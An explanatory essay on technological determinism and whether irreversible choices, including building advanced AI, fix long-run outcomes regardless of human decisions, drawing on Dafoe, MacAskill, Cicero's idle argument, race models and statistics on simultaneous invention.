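# Whether the long-run outcomes of irreversible technological choices are fixed regardless of human decisions

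## The question and its background

Technological determinism is a family of claims about how technology and society affect each other. Some defenders hold that technology develops largely by its own logic, others that it strongly shapes the societies that use it, and many hold both. One question within that family is whether an irreversible choice, such as a government or company building something it cannot later unbuild, makes much difference to the world a few centuries later.

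Two essays from 2025 give opposite answers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least "to a first approximation". They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, whatever anyone now decides. The three write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so the conclusion suits their business. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can slow the stream with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor.

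The philosopher William MacAskill defends the contrary view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes, such as a global concentration of power or the settlement of space, will shape the future for about as long as civilisation lasts. In an earlier book he compared history to molten glass, saying that society is still soft enough to take many shapes but may at some point cool and set. The philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes this passage in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022).

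MacAskill also pictures history as a landscape with valleys, where a ball rolls over hills for a long time before coming to rest. Both sides can therefore accept that history may settle down, but they disagree about whether there is one valley or several, and whether anyone can steer towards a particular one. Barnett and colleagues write mostly about which technologies will exist, and MacAskill about whose values will govern once they do. He thinks advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all economically and militarily important work) is very likely to arrive this century. A reader could accept most of the first essay's claims about inventions and also accept the second's claims about values.

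Writers on both sides rely on a few terms. An *irreversible choice* is one that nobody can undo later, or could undo only with losses nobody would accept. *Convergence* means that different starting points or choices lead to the same later state. *Path dependence* means that the later state depends on which earlier events happened to occur. *Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model for working them out.

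Irreversibility does not imply path dependence, because a choice can be impossible to undo and still make little difference in the end. The United States' test of an atomic bomb in 1945 was irreversible, since nobody could return the world to a state in which the bomb was untried. But if the Americans had held back and another country had tested a bomb some years later, the world of 1970 might have contained much the same arsenals.

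### Four things that "inevitable" can mean

People who call a technology inevitable may have any of four claims in mind:

1. **Arrival.** Somebody will make it sooner or later.
2. **Timing and order.** It will come at about a certain date, after some technologies and before others.
3. **Form.** It will take a certain design, because the alternatives do not work or cannot compete.
4. **Long-run effects.** It will do certain things to the world, whoever builds it and however they use it.

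These can come apart, and nuclear fission is a case where they did.

There is a strong case that the discovery of nuclear fission was inevitable. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, reporting that research in France and the United States made a chain reaction in uranium almost certain in the near future. The historian G. Pascal Zachary retells the episode in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Laboratories in several countries were doing similar research, so it is hard to name a decision that would have kept fission unknown for long.

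The timing of new technologies seems only partly fixed. Part of the order looks forced. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. The date of the atomic bomb looks less fixed. Einstein's letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb before Germany could, but as Zachary notes, Germany never made a sustained effort. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States might well have spent far less, and the bomb might have come after the first nuclear power stations instead of before them.

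Engineers had considerable freedom in how they designed nuclear reactors. American power companies mostly settled on reactors that use ordinary water, while Canada built its programme on heavy water and Britain began with graphite and gas. The political theorist Langdon Winner thought there was much less freedom in the politics of nuclear power. In Dafoe's summary, Winner argued that wind and solar power permit a decentralised politics, whereas nuclear power needs central development and a coercive apparatus to prevent abuse. If that is right, a country with nuclear power needs both, whichever type of reactor it chooses.

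The discovery of nuclear fission has had quite different long-run effects on electricity generation and on weapons. Barnett and colleagues concede that the United States came close to ending nuclear power, which they explain by noting that coal, oil, gas and dams also make electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and states kept building and stockpiling them despite efforts at control. Yet even the weapons' long-run effect remains open, since the same physics of uranium allows both a large nuclear war and eight decades without one, and those outcomes produce enormously different worlds.

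An argument for inevitability in one of these senses may therefore give little support for inevitability in another. Much of the evidence that Barnett and colleagues offer consists of inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. This evidence bears on whether and when a technology arrives, but their conclusion covers the future course of civilisation, which also includes technology's form and long-run effects.

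### From Marx to the constructivists

Karl Marx wrote the most quoted sentence in the history of technological determinism: "The handmill gives you society with the feudal lord". The steam mill, he added, gives you the industrial capitalist. In *Marx and the Machine* (1984), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie considered the line bad history and a poor guide to Marx. Citing the historian Marc Bloch, he noted that feudal lords tried to suppress handmills because they could collect more dues from a central water mill. In *Capital*, where Marx discussed machinery at length, he argued nearly the reverse, that social relations shaped the technology when large-scale mechanised production arrived.

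MacKenzie also separated two theses that the word "determinism" conflates. The first is that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. A person can hold the first without the second. For example, factory owners might choose machines that suit them, which would be a social cause, and those machines might then transform everyone's lives. In terms of the four senses, the first thesis concerns effects, and the second concerns arrival, timing and form. A determinist needs both to argue that the whole outcome is beyond human choice.

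MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, noted that "to determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel. This allows a milder reading of determinism, in which technology limits what people can do but leaves the rest to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes a similar view of AI. It grants that physical and energetic constraints will almost certainly apply to future systems, but criticizes determinism for leaving out agency and conflict.

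The term "technological determinism" probably goes back to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who died in 1929. The sociologist William Ogburn then popularized the idea with his theory of cultural lag, in which machinery changes first and law, custom and family life adjust afterwards, often late. People still make decisions in his account, but mostly about how to adjust to new machinery.

After the Second World War, writing on this theme became more pessimistic. In a 1954 book, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a society ruled by *la technique*, his term for all the methods that people adopt because they are efficient. On his account, people still choose, but under pressure to choose the efficient method. Lewis Mumford, the American historian and critic, wrote of "the Machine", with human beings as its cogs. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) groups such ideas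 under headings that include momentum, evolution, determinism and drift.

According to UMSL's lecture notes *Technological Determinism*, Ellul thought technology was taking on the characteristics of something autonomous, and Winner thought people may control individual developments but nobody controls innovation as a whole. Neither thought that machines literally have wills. By "drift" Winner meant the accumulated consequences that nobody intended and everyone then adapts to. This is a claim about a lack of control, and it is compatible with many possible futures.

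In the 1980s a younger group of sociologists and historians rejected all of this. They studied particular inventions closely and consistently found people with interests and rival visions, and many dead ends. Early on, nobody knew what a bicycle or an aeroplane would look like, and several designs competed. *Critical Constructivism* traces the change to work such as that of Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker in 1987, after which scholars no longer accepted that technology follows a unique track or that its social consequences can be deduced from it. Presenting a collection of essays on the subject, MIT Press (1994) reported that historians who had looked closely at the origins of technologies generally regarded them as social products, open to democratic control. Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell, a centre of this school, hoping to explain long-run patterns. He recalls the department telling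 him that technological determinism was a straw man, a view no serious scholar held.

Some 25 years ago, Winner complained that the constructivists had not noticed the gap between their theories and the conviction, widespread outside the universities, that people must scramble to keep up with developments beyond their judgement. Zachary, who quotes the complaint, thinks nothing fundamental has changed since. His main example is a 2025 lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who treats AI as a force acting on society from outside even as he calls for laws to control it. The builders of AI write in similar terms. In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes how humanity learned to "melt sand" and ended up with thinking machines. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) points out that his account omits the competing research programmes and the enormous investments, which makes a series of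 decisions look like a natural process.

### Close up and from far away

Dafoe's own contribution was to ask why capable scholars kept reaching opposite conclusions. He told 80,000 Hours that the reason was the scale at which they worked. Researchers who study people and daily events up close tend to find that individuals and their ideas made the difference, while those who compare centuries or whole civilisations tend to find patterns that no individual seems to have affected.

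He explains with an imaginary science of water. One group of scientists studies wind and finds that it raises ripples. Another throws stones into the water and finds that stones make waves. Then an eccentric who has travelled the world reports that the water stands highest when the Moon is overhead, though he cannot explain why. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss him merely because he lacks a mechanism, since the tides are real and the mechanism can come later. (For history, Dafoe's proposed mechanism is military and economic competition.)

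The comparison answers one bad reason for ignoring long-run patterns, though it is weaker as evidence that history has tides. A close-up study may miss a slow force, but a long-range study misses the options people did not take. A chart of transistor density over fifty years, for example, leaves out the chips that nobody decided to make. The comparison also depends on the scales hardly interacting. Thrown stones cannot change the time of high water, but a small event might conceivably change the long-run course of human affairs. Determinists and their critics disagree mostly about whether it can.

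Dafoe also distinguishes several varieties of determinism, and they differ a good deal in how much they leave to choice.

*Technological politics* is the idea that people pursue political aims through design. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Robert Moses, the New York planner, allegedly had bridges built too low for buses, which would have kept people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beaches. In these examples, technology shapes behaviour strongly because somebody decided that it should.

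The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* to describe how a system becomes harder to change as money and expertise accumulate around it. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, for example, a dense centre for pedestrians became very hard to create. Early decisions matter much more than later ones in such cases, which is a form of path dependence. Dafoe suspects that people claim path dependence too often, since some technologies were better and would have become dominant anyway.

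*Unintended consequences* are an unusual kind of determinism, in which the outcome may depend heavily on what people do but hardly at all on what they wanted. Dafoe borrows Winner's picture of societies adrift on a sea of such consequences, pushed one way and then another by each new invention. Neither a fixed structure nor anyone's plan determines their direction.

Dafoe also points to long-run trends. By his account, Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of growth within about a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. Transistor density rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. He quotes the writer Robert Wright's remark that archaeologists notice "the deeper you dig, the simpler the society". Farming is Dafoe's counterexample to the objection that people simply got the growth and better chips they wanted. It probably made the median person less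 healthy for thousands of years, but it spread anyway. He concludes that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system can resist efforts to change it.

Of the four varieties, only the long-run trends lend much support to the idea that the outcome would be the same whatever anyone chose. The other three describe technologies with powerful effects, but in each case a different decision at the right moment could have led to a different outcome.

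### An old quarrel in the debate about AI

Current arguments about AI show the same division. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sorted the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They found that the two camps disagree less about the machines than about the history of technology. The camps differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or stalls over the long term.

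Fisher and Severini's best illustration is a dispute between two forecasters. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", sees exponential growth throughout history. Theodore Modis thinks this growth is the middle of an S-curve and will flatten. Modis's own research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book, so their disagreement can hardly be about the facts. Modis's preferred curve has also produced a poor forecast. In 2005 he used one to estimate that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, but by the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the American figure was about 92 per cent and still rising.

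Other sceptics decline to forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, and Fisher and Severini read this as a response to deep uncertainty about a technology with uses across the economy.

Fisher and Severini reached their conclusion by interpreting texts, without surveying what researchers believe, and they somewhat overstate it when they treat all three questions as beyond scientific proof. Anyone can test whether a machine matches people at a given task, and enough such tests will settle much of what matters in the first question, however philosophers define "intelligence". The other two questions are harder to test because they concern the course of history, which has happened only once.

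Fisher and Severini also argue that believing advanced AI is inevitable gives states and companies a strong motive to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they suggest, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since the Americans hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was making no sustained effort to build one.

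## Fixed regardless of decisions, or fixed through them

If advanced AI becomes inevitable mainly because powerful competitors believe it is, as Fisher and Severini suggest, then those competitors' decisions will have made it inevitable. People call such an outcome "determined", but they also use the word for a different case, in which AI would have arrived whatever the competitors decided.

*Causal determinism* is the view that each state of the world allows only one future. *Fatalism* is the view that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. *Insensitivity to choice* is the more modest claim that the outcome would be about the same whichever of the available options people chose.

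Causal determinism has no bearing on whether a decision makes a difference. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but its answer depends on which keys someone presses. In *Nature and history*, Bouterse (2016) illustrates this with two imaginary sets of deterministic histories. Histories that begin almost alike diverge in the first set and converge in the second, so a small change would matter greatly in the first and little in the second. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the world is deterministic and that the First World War might not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, or that chance plays a part in history and the war was coming anyway.

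Someone with a decision to make can leave causal determinism aside and ask only what would follow from each option.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew an argument that skips this question. They called it the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), gives it in roughly these steps:

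1. If your fate is to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If your fate is not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Your fate is one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that the argument can be made without fate, by replacing "your fate is to recover" with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover". This version seems to rely only on logic, and it would apply to any future event.

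The argument goes wrong in its first two steps. If it is true that you will recover, then whatever you actually do about the doctor is compatible with your recovery. It does not follow that you would also have recovered if you had done the opposite, since calling the doctor may be the reason you will recover.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, made much the same reply, although he believed in fate. He held that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other facts are "condestinate", in Rackham's translation, meaning that they are fated together. It cannot be fated that Laius will father Oedipus "whether or not" he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia with or without an opponent. Likewise, the doctor's visit may be fated just as much as the recovery.

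This removes the general argument for idleness, though it leaves open which facts are simple. Chrysippus's own example is doubtful, because Socrates died by drinking hemlock after an Athenian court condemned him, and in Plato's *Crito* he refuses an escape his friends have arranged. It is much easier to accept that he would have died *eventually*, whatever he did.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, was dissatisfied with the reply and argued instead that if earlier causes produce everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. This is the problem of free will, which philosophers still debate. A patient does not have to solve it before calling a doctor, because even a patient who thinks Carneades was wrong about freedom will want to know whether doctors help.

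Chrysippus's reply to the idle argument works just as well against the version people now apply to technology. In that version, there is no point in trying to influence whether advanced AI is built, because either somebody will build it or nobody will. But advanced AI will be built only if people raise money, order chips and train models. If it is certain to be built, then those decisions are part of what is certain.

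Barnett and colleagues have a better argument than this because they name physical constraints and economic incentives as causes. Physical constraints operate whatever anyone thinks of them. Incentives, however, work only through decisions, such as an investor's decision to fund a project or an engineer's decision to build it. To conclude that choices hardly matter, Barnett and colleagues must also assume that if some of these people chose differently, others would take their place and the result would be much the same. This assumption, that the outcome is insensitive to their choices, may well be true of many technologies, but only evidence about the likely replacements can support it.

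### A definition

Suppose somebody must choose from a set of options. An outcome *O* at a time *T* is *decision-independent* for that person when, for every pair of options *d* and *d′*,

P(*O* at *T* | do *d*) ≈ P(*O* at *T* | do *d′*).

In words, the outcome is about equally probable whichever option the person takes. The "do" means that the definition concerns what would happen if the person took an option, with everything that led up to the choice left as it was. This can differ from what we would infer from learning which option they took. For example, people who have called a doctor this week are more likely to die this month than people who have not, because most people who call doctors are ill. Learning of a call therefore suggests a higher risk of death, even if making the call does not raise that risk.

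The philosopher James Woodward, quoted in Bakaiev's thesis on historical counterfactuals, defines causation similarly, saying that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed only X would change Y or its probability. An outcome is decision-independent if the available options have almost no such influence on it.

How close the probabilities must be depends on the stakes. A difference of one percentage point matters far more if the outcome is a nuclear war than if it is rain tomorrow. Any sufficiently detailed outcome, such as a war that begins at a particular minute, is very improbable whatever anyone does, so its probability can differ only slightly between decisions. To avoid counting every such outcome as decision-independent, one has to compare the probabilities of the whole range of rival outcomes.

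The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed a closely related measure for history in *Historical contingency* (1997). She places necessity and contingency at opposite ends of a scale, where an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Historians can then discuss necessity without first settling the problem of free will, and they can say that an event had causes without implying that it had to happen. In a later book she calls the underlying property *stability*, the tendency of a system to return to a state after a small disturbance. Farr (2021), in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem*, reports that she treats stability as independent of determinism, though people often confuse the two.

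Her measure can differ from decision-independence, because she considers changes in any of the circumstances, while the definition above covers only changes that somebody can choose. A lottery draw is extremely sensitive to how the balls start out, yet an honest operator who starts the machine a second later leaves every ticket with the same chance as before. *How fragile was history?* applies this thought to the long-run future. Effort is useless if rigid laws govern history, because the result is already set, and also if history is extremely fragile, because nobody can tell which way an action will push it. The essay suggests that the truth is probably somewhere between. A reader's comment points out that the climate is chaotic, but we can know that pumping greenhouse gases into it is a bad idea without being able to forecast the weather, which is a good reason to doubt the fragile extreme.

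### Four things the answer depends on

To judge whether an outcome would be the same whatever people decided, we first have to specify who is choosing, which options they have, how precisely to describe the outcome and when to observe it.

Whether an outcome is fixed regardless of decisions depends on whose decisions are meant, because people differ in power. One voter almost never changes the result of a national election, but the electorate as a whole decides it.

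The list of options is harder to agree on. Bouterse suggests counting as historically possible anything that our knowledge of the time and place does not rule out. Franz Ferdinand's survival on 28 June 1914 passes this test, since people do survive assassination attempts. Julius Caesar wearing a watch fails it, although no law of physics forbids it. People can still disagree about how the test applies to the present. A worldwide halt to making advanced chips is physically possible, but some people would say that it is not a serious option for any government. A determinist who counts only politically likely choices will find that choices change little, while a critic who counts everything people could physically do will find that they change a great deal, even though the two may agree on all the facts.

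How specifically an outcome is described matters at least as much. Bakaiev points out that a great European war early in the twentieth century had many possible causes, and a war beginning on 28 July 1914 had far fewer, so the vaguer event looks more inevitable. *How fragile was history?* contrasts relativity, which somebody would have discovered without Einstein, with *The Brothers Karamazov*, which nobody but Dostoyevsky would have written. A vague description can also hide what people care about. Suppose a decision shifts thirty percentage points of probability from a future in which elected governments control a technology to one in which a dictator does. Anyone who describes both futures as "the technology exists" will conclude that the decision changed nothing. Barnett and colleagues use this kind of vague description when they say that humanity will develop *roughly* the same technologies.

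The effects of a decision can shrink or grow over time. Bakaiev's main example is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who may have meant to create a province of Marcomannia in what is now the Czech Republic and Slovakia before a revolt in the east distracted him in AD 175. Bakaiev thinks the province would probably have made little difference in the long run, because the Romans would have withdrawn in the following century and the Huns would have come in the fifth. He infers that the long-term course of history is closer to necessity than short-term events are.

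One imagined province is weak support for such a general conclusion, and *How fragile was history?* gives a reason to expect the opposite. Tiny changes in timing alter which sperm fertilises which egg, so a different person is born, who then disturbs the timing of other people's lives. The essay suggests that none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning to conceive. By the same reasoning, a new Roman province could have changed who was born well before the fifth century, so that someone else was born instead of Attila. Nomads might still have invaded Europe, but an invasion under another leader could have gone quite differently. Over long periods, then, the broad outline of history may be stable while nearly all the details change, and a general rule is not enough to tell whether a particular outcome belongs to the outline or the details.

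### A marble, an asteroid and a race

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom. Its position depends on where it was released a quarter of a second earlier, but no longer does after a minute. The final position is decision-independent if a person can choose only the point of release, but not if they can also tip the bowl over.

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, argued that scientists can sometimes explain a result without knowing its actual cause. His example, as Pendergraft describes it in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, is a population with two inherited traits, A and B, in which natural selection favours whichever trait is rarer. If A is rare, its carriers leave more offspring and A spreads, but if A is common, B spreads. The population settles at the same mixture from almost any starting point, so a biologist can explain the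 mixture without knowing its history. Sober called such an equilibrium *global* when every starting point leads to it and *local* when only some do.

The word "almost" is needed because selection cannot bring A back if every carrier dies. The population then stays all B. This is an *absorbing state*, one that the system cannot leave. So even a system that tends very strongly towards one equilibrium can contain a few irreversible events that put that equilibrium out of reach.

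Sober took his example to show that some explanations don't identify a cause. Pendergraft replies that they do give causal information, about the conditions a system must meet to reach equilibrium. Those conditions are the useful part of the explanation for anyone with a decision to make. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in the office for hours. Its temperature no longer depends on how hot it was at the start, but it still depends on the office thermostat, which somebody set. Similarly, if economic competition pulls societies towards the same technologies, someone may still be able to change the terms of the competition.

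Astronomers can sometimes predict an asteroid impact years ahead, but a predictable impact is not necessarily fixed regardless of human decisions. The impact is decision-independent for the mayor of a city beneath it, though the mayor can reduce the number of deaths by ordering an evacuation. A space agency with enough warning may be able to prevent the impact itself. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The regularity that makes an asteroid predictable also lets engineers work out how to deflect it. But an agency that could have deflected it with a small push ten years earlier may be able to do nothing in the final week.

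A race between firms is the case closest to the argument about AI. Suppose three firms are trying to build a technology by a certain date, and each one that tries has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others.

| Firms that keep going | Chance that somebody builds it by the date |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0% |

If one of the three firms drops out while the other two carry on, the chance that the technology gets built falls by less than one percentage point, so each firm can truthfully tell the public that its own withdrawal would hardly change anything. But if all three stop, nobody builds it. The firms can therefore prevent the technology together even though none of them can prevent it alone, just as an electorate has influence even though no single voter has much.

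The figures assume that the firms' chances of success are independent and that the other two firms do not react when one withdraws. If all three would fail for the same reason, one firm's withdrawal would matter even less. If it led both rivals to slow down, so that each had only a 50 per cent chance of success by the date, the chance that at least one succeeds would drop to 75 per cent, and the firm that left would have had considerable influence. Whether rivals would react like this depends on what each gains by winning. Even if they do not react, one firm's exit raises each rival's chance of being first from about one in three to about one in two, so a single decision affects which firm wins much more than whether any firm does.

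Philosophers call causes that back each other up in this way redundant. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* illustrates the idea with two bowlers, Hit and Miss. Hit's heavy ball knocks Miss's ball out of the way and then topples the pin. Hit's throw caused the pin to fall, even though Miss's ball would otherwise have knocked it down. Likewise, a firm that wins the race causes an outcome that it could hardly have prevented alone. Whether that excuses the firm is a separate moral question.

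Having several ways to reach an outcome also doesn't make it certain. Bakaiev notes that six assassins were waiting for Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, which made his death likely. Even so, the plot had almost failed when Gavrilo Princip happened to meet him.

A determinist can still object that the three firms have no way to stop together, so joint withdrawal is not a real option. That may be correct, but the objection is then about people's inability to coordinate, which depends on treaties, regulators and trust, and is little evidence of any logic internal to technology.

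### Fixed all along, or fixed from some point on

The claim that the long-run outcome of an irreversible choice is fixed regardless of human decisions can mean either that no decision affects the outcome, not even the irreversible choice itself, or that no decision people make after that choice affects it.

MacAskill's picture of a ball rolling over a landscape illustrates how an outcome can be fixed regardless of decisions or through them. If there is only one valley, the ball ends up in it however people push. If the ball is on a ridge between two valleys, a light push determines which one it enters, and once it is well down the slope, a push of that strength can't bring it back. In both landscapes, people at the bottom would find it equally useless to push. A reader commenting on *How fragile was history?* similarly says that our decisions could make all the difference if we are between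 two attractor states.

Bouterse describes the history of science in similar terms. Someone who believes that early events shape later science should expect the science of 2065 to have been much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because by 2015 scientists had passed by many paths that were once open. Those who think science converges will say that nearly all the paths open in 1915 would have led to roughly the same place.

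The claim that "nothing we do afterwards will make any difference" has opposite implications for someone about to make an irreversible choice, depending on how it is read. If every path leads to the same outcome, the choice hardly affects that outcome, so the person may have reason to worry less and can decide on other grounds, such as speed or cost. If the choice determines the outcome, it has the influence that later decisions would otherwise have had, and nobody will be able to correct a mistake, which may be a reason to take far more care.

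Being careful will often mean waiting, because people who have not yet committed can still learn and change their minds. But waiting keeps the options open only if nobody else makes the irreversible choice in the meantime. In the race, if a single firm pauses to think, there is still a 99 per cent chance that one of its rivals will build the technology by the same date.

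## Do inventions arrive whatever anyone decides?

Barnett and colleagues think that inventors have usually been in the position of the three firms in that race. If one of them had stopped, somebody else would have produced much the same thing soon afterwards. Their argument starts from the way inventions depend on one another. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before people could generate it. They call the resulting structure a "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which a player has to acquire some technologies to unlock others. The argument goes roughly like this:

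1. Each invention needs certain earlier ones.
2. Once those exist, somebody soon makes the next.
3. It matters little who does so, or in what kind of society, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. So human choices have little effect on which technologies appear, or in what order.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, but it leaves the order of many inventions open. If invention B needs A, and D needs C, people could still make the four in six different orders. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He thinks people could develop defences against cyberattacks before the attacks themselves.

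The conclusion therefore depends on steps 2 and 3. Barnett and colleagues support them by citing inventions that several people made independently and similarities between societies that had no contact.

### How often do two people have the same idea?

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

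In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He pointed to the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his discoveries to himself. Other people later made the same discoveries.

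Ogburn and Thomas collected inventions with several inventors but did not count those with only one, so their list cannot show what share of inventions had several. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists establish only that simultaneous discovery can happen. Fame makes the lists more biased, because famous inventions tend to be those that many people were already trying to make, and historians search their origins for rival claimants.

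Clancy therefore reviewed studies that start from a whole population of ideas. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American scientists whether anyone had already beaten them to the result of their current project, and 1.2 per cent said yes. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure, 2.9 per cent, for protein structures between 1999 and 2017. Their figure is unusually reliable because biologists deposit finished structures in a shared database before publication, so the database records rival teams even when only one becomes known. Clancy estimates the rate for scientific papers at 2 to 3 per cent.

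The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) draws the opposite lesson from the same survey. In *Convergence*, he considers scientists' own reports of losing such races the strongest evidence that simultaneous discovery is everywhere, and he cites Hagstrom's finding that about six in ten had lost at least one. The two figures are compatible, because most scientists can lose a race at some point even if very few projects end that way. A scientist who completes forty projects in a career, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a rival getting there first, has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least once.

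For patents, the rate of strictly simultaneous invention looks far lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same thing. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions with some 6.3 million patents, a rate of about 0.02 per cent. Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe which found that in 45 per cent of such disputes, both parties could prove they had working models within six months of each other, but this figure applies only to disputed claims, which were rare.

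Clancy also estimates that up to 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented over the following decade. In the sample he uses, examiners cited 14 per cent of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application, and he assumes that at most 57 per cent of those rejections ended the application. He puts little weight on the estimate because it includes people who copied an invention and hoped the examiner would not notice, and omits people who found the earlier patent and gave up.

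Merton explained low rates of simultaneous discovery by arguing that scientists drop a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so many discoveries that look solitary would have had a second discoverer a little later. This is surely true of some discoveries, so counts of simultaneous discovery understate how replaceable the discoverers were. But if a discovery made twice supports the hypothesis, and a discovery made once is treated as one that would have been made twice, no count could be evidence against it. Cavendish is a fairer test because he kept his results to himself and gave nobody a reason to stop, but he is only one scientist, and a famous one.

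Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled 1,546 cases and found that the numbers with two, three, four or more discoverers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern typical of rare chance events. Kelly concludes that inventors are close to interchangeable. But under a Poisson distribution, some ideas would have no discoverer even if inventors were interchangeable. If each idea within reach attracted one discoverer on average, 26 per cent of ideas would have two or more, 37 per cent would have exactly one, and 37 per cent would have none.

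The long-run effect of a discoverer's decision to give up depends on whether somebody else would *eventually* make the discovery. Clancy estimates how likely this is by assuming that the chance of somebody else succeeding is the same every year. The table extends his calculation to a century.

| Yearly chance that somebody else succeeds | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (roughly Clancy's figure for patents) | 15% | 55% |
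| 2.5% (a typical scientific paper) | 40% | 92% |
| 10% (Clancy's supposition for an important idea) | 88% | over 99.9% |

The first two figures in the middle column support the view that choices matter, and most of the last column supports Barnett and colleagues, though both sets of figures come from the same rates. A constant chance is a doubtful assumption over a century, because later work may make a missed idea obvious, or everyone may move on to other subjects.

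The bottom row is a supposition, but there is good evidence that important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that several teams solved also collected more citations over five years, 26 against 17. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust, but not its branches and twigs. He considers ideas most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Companies and governments already expect advanced AI to matter enormously, so the low average rates give little reason to expect that it might go uninvented.

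Still, how many people work on a problem is partly a matter of decision. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. He noted that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If a funding body supported only one team per problem to save money, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

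### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation and his own had developed separately for more than ten thousand years. Barnett and colleagues stress that both nevertheless had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. They infer that certain technologies and institutions have to emerge at certain stages.

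Kelly tried to measure this kind of resemblance. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean identical sequences.

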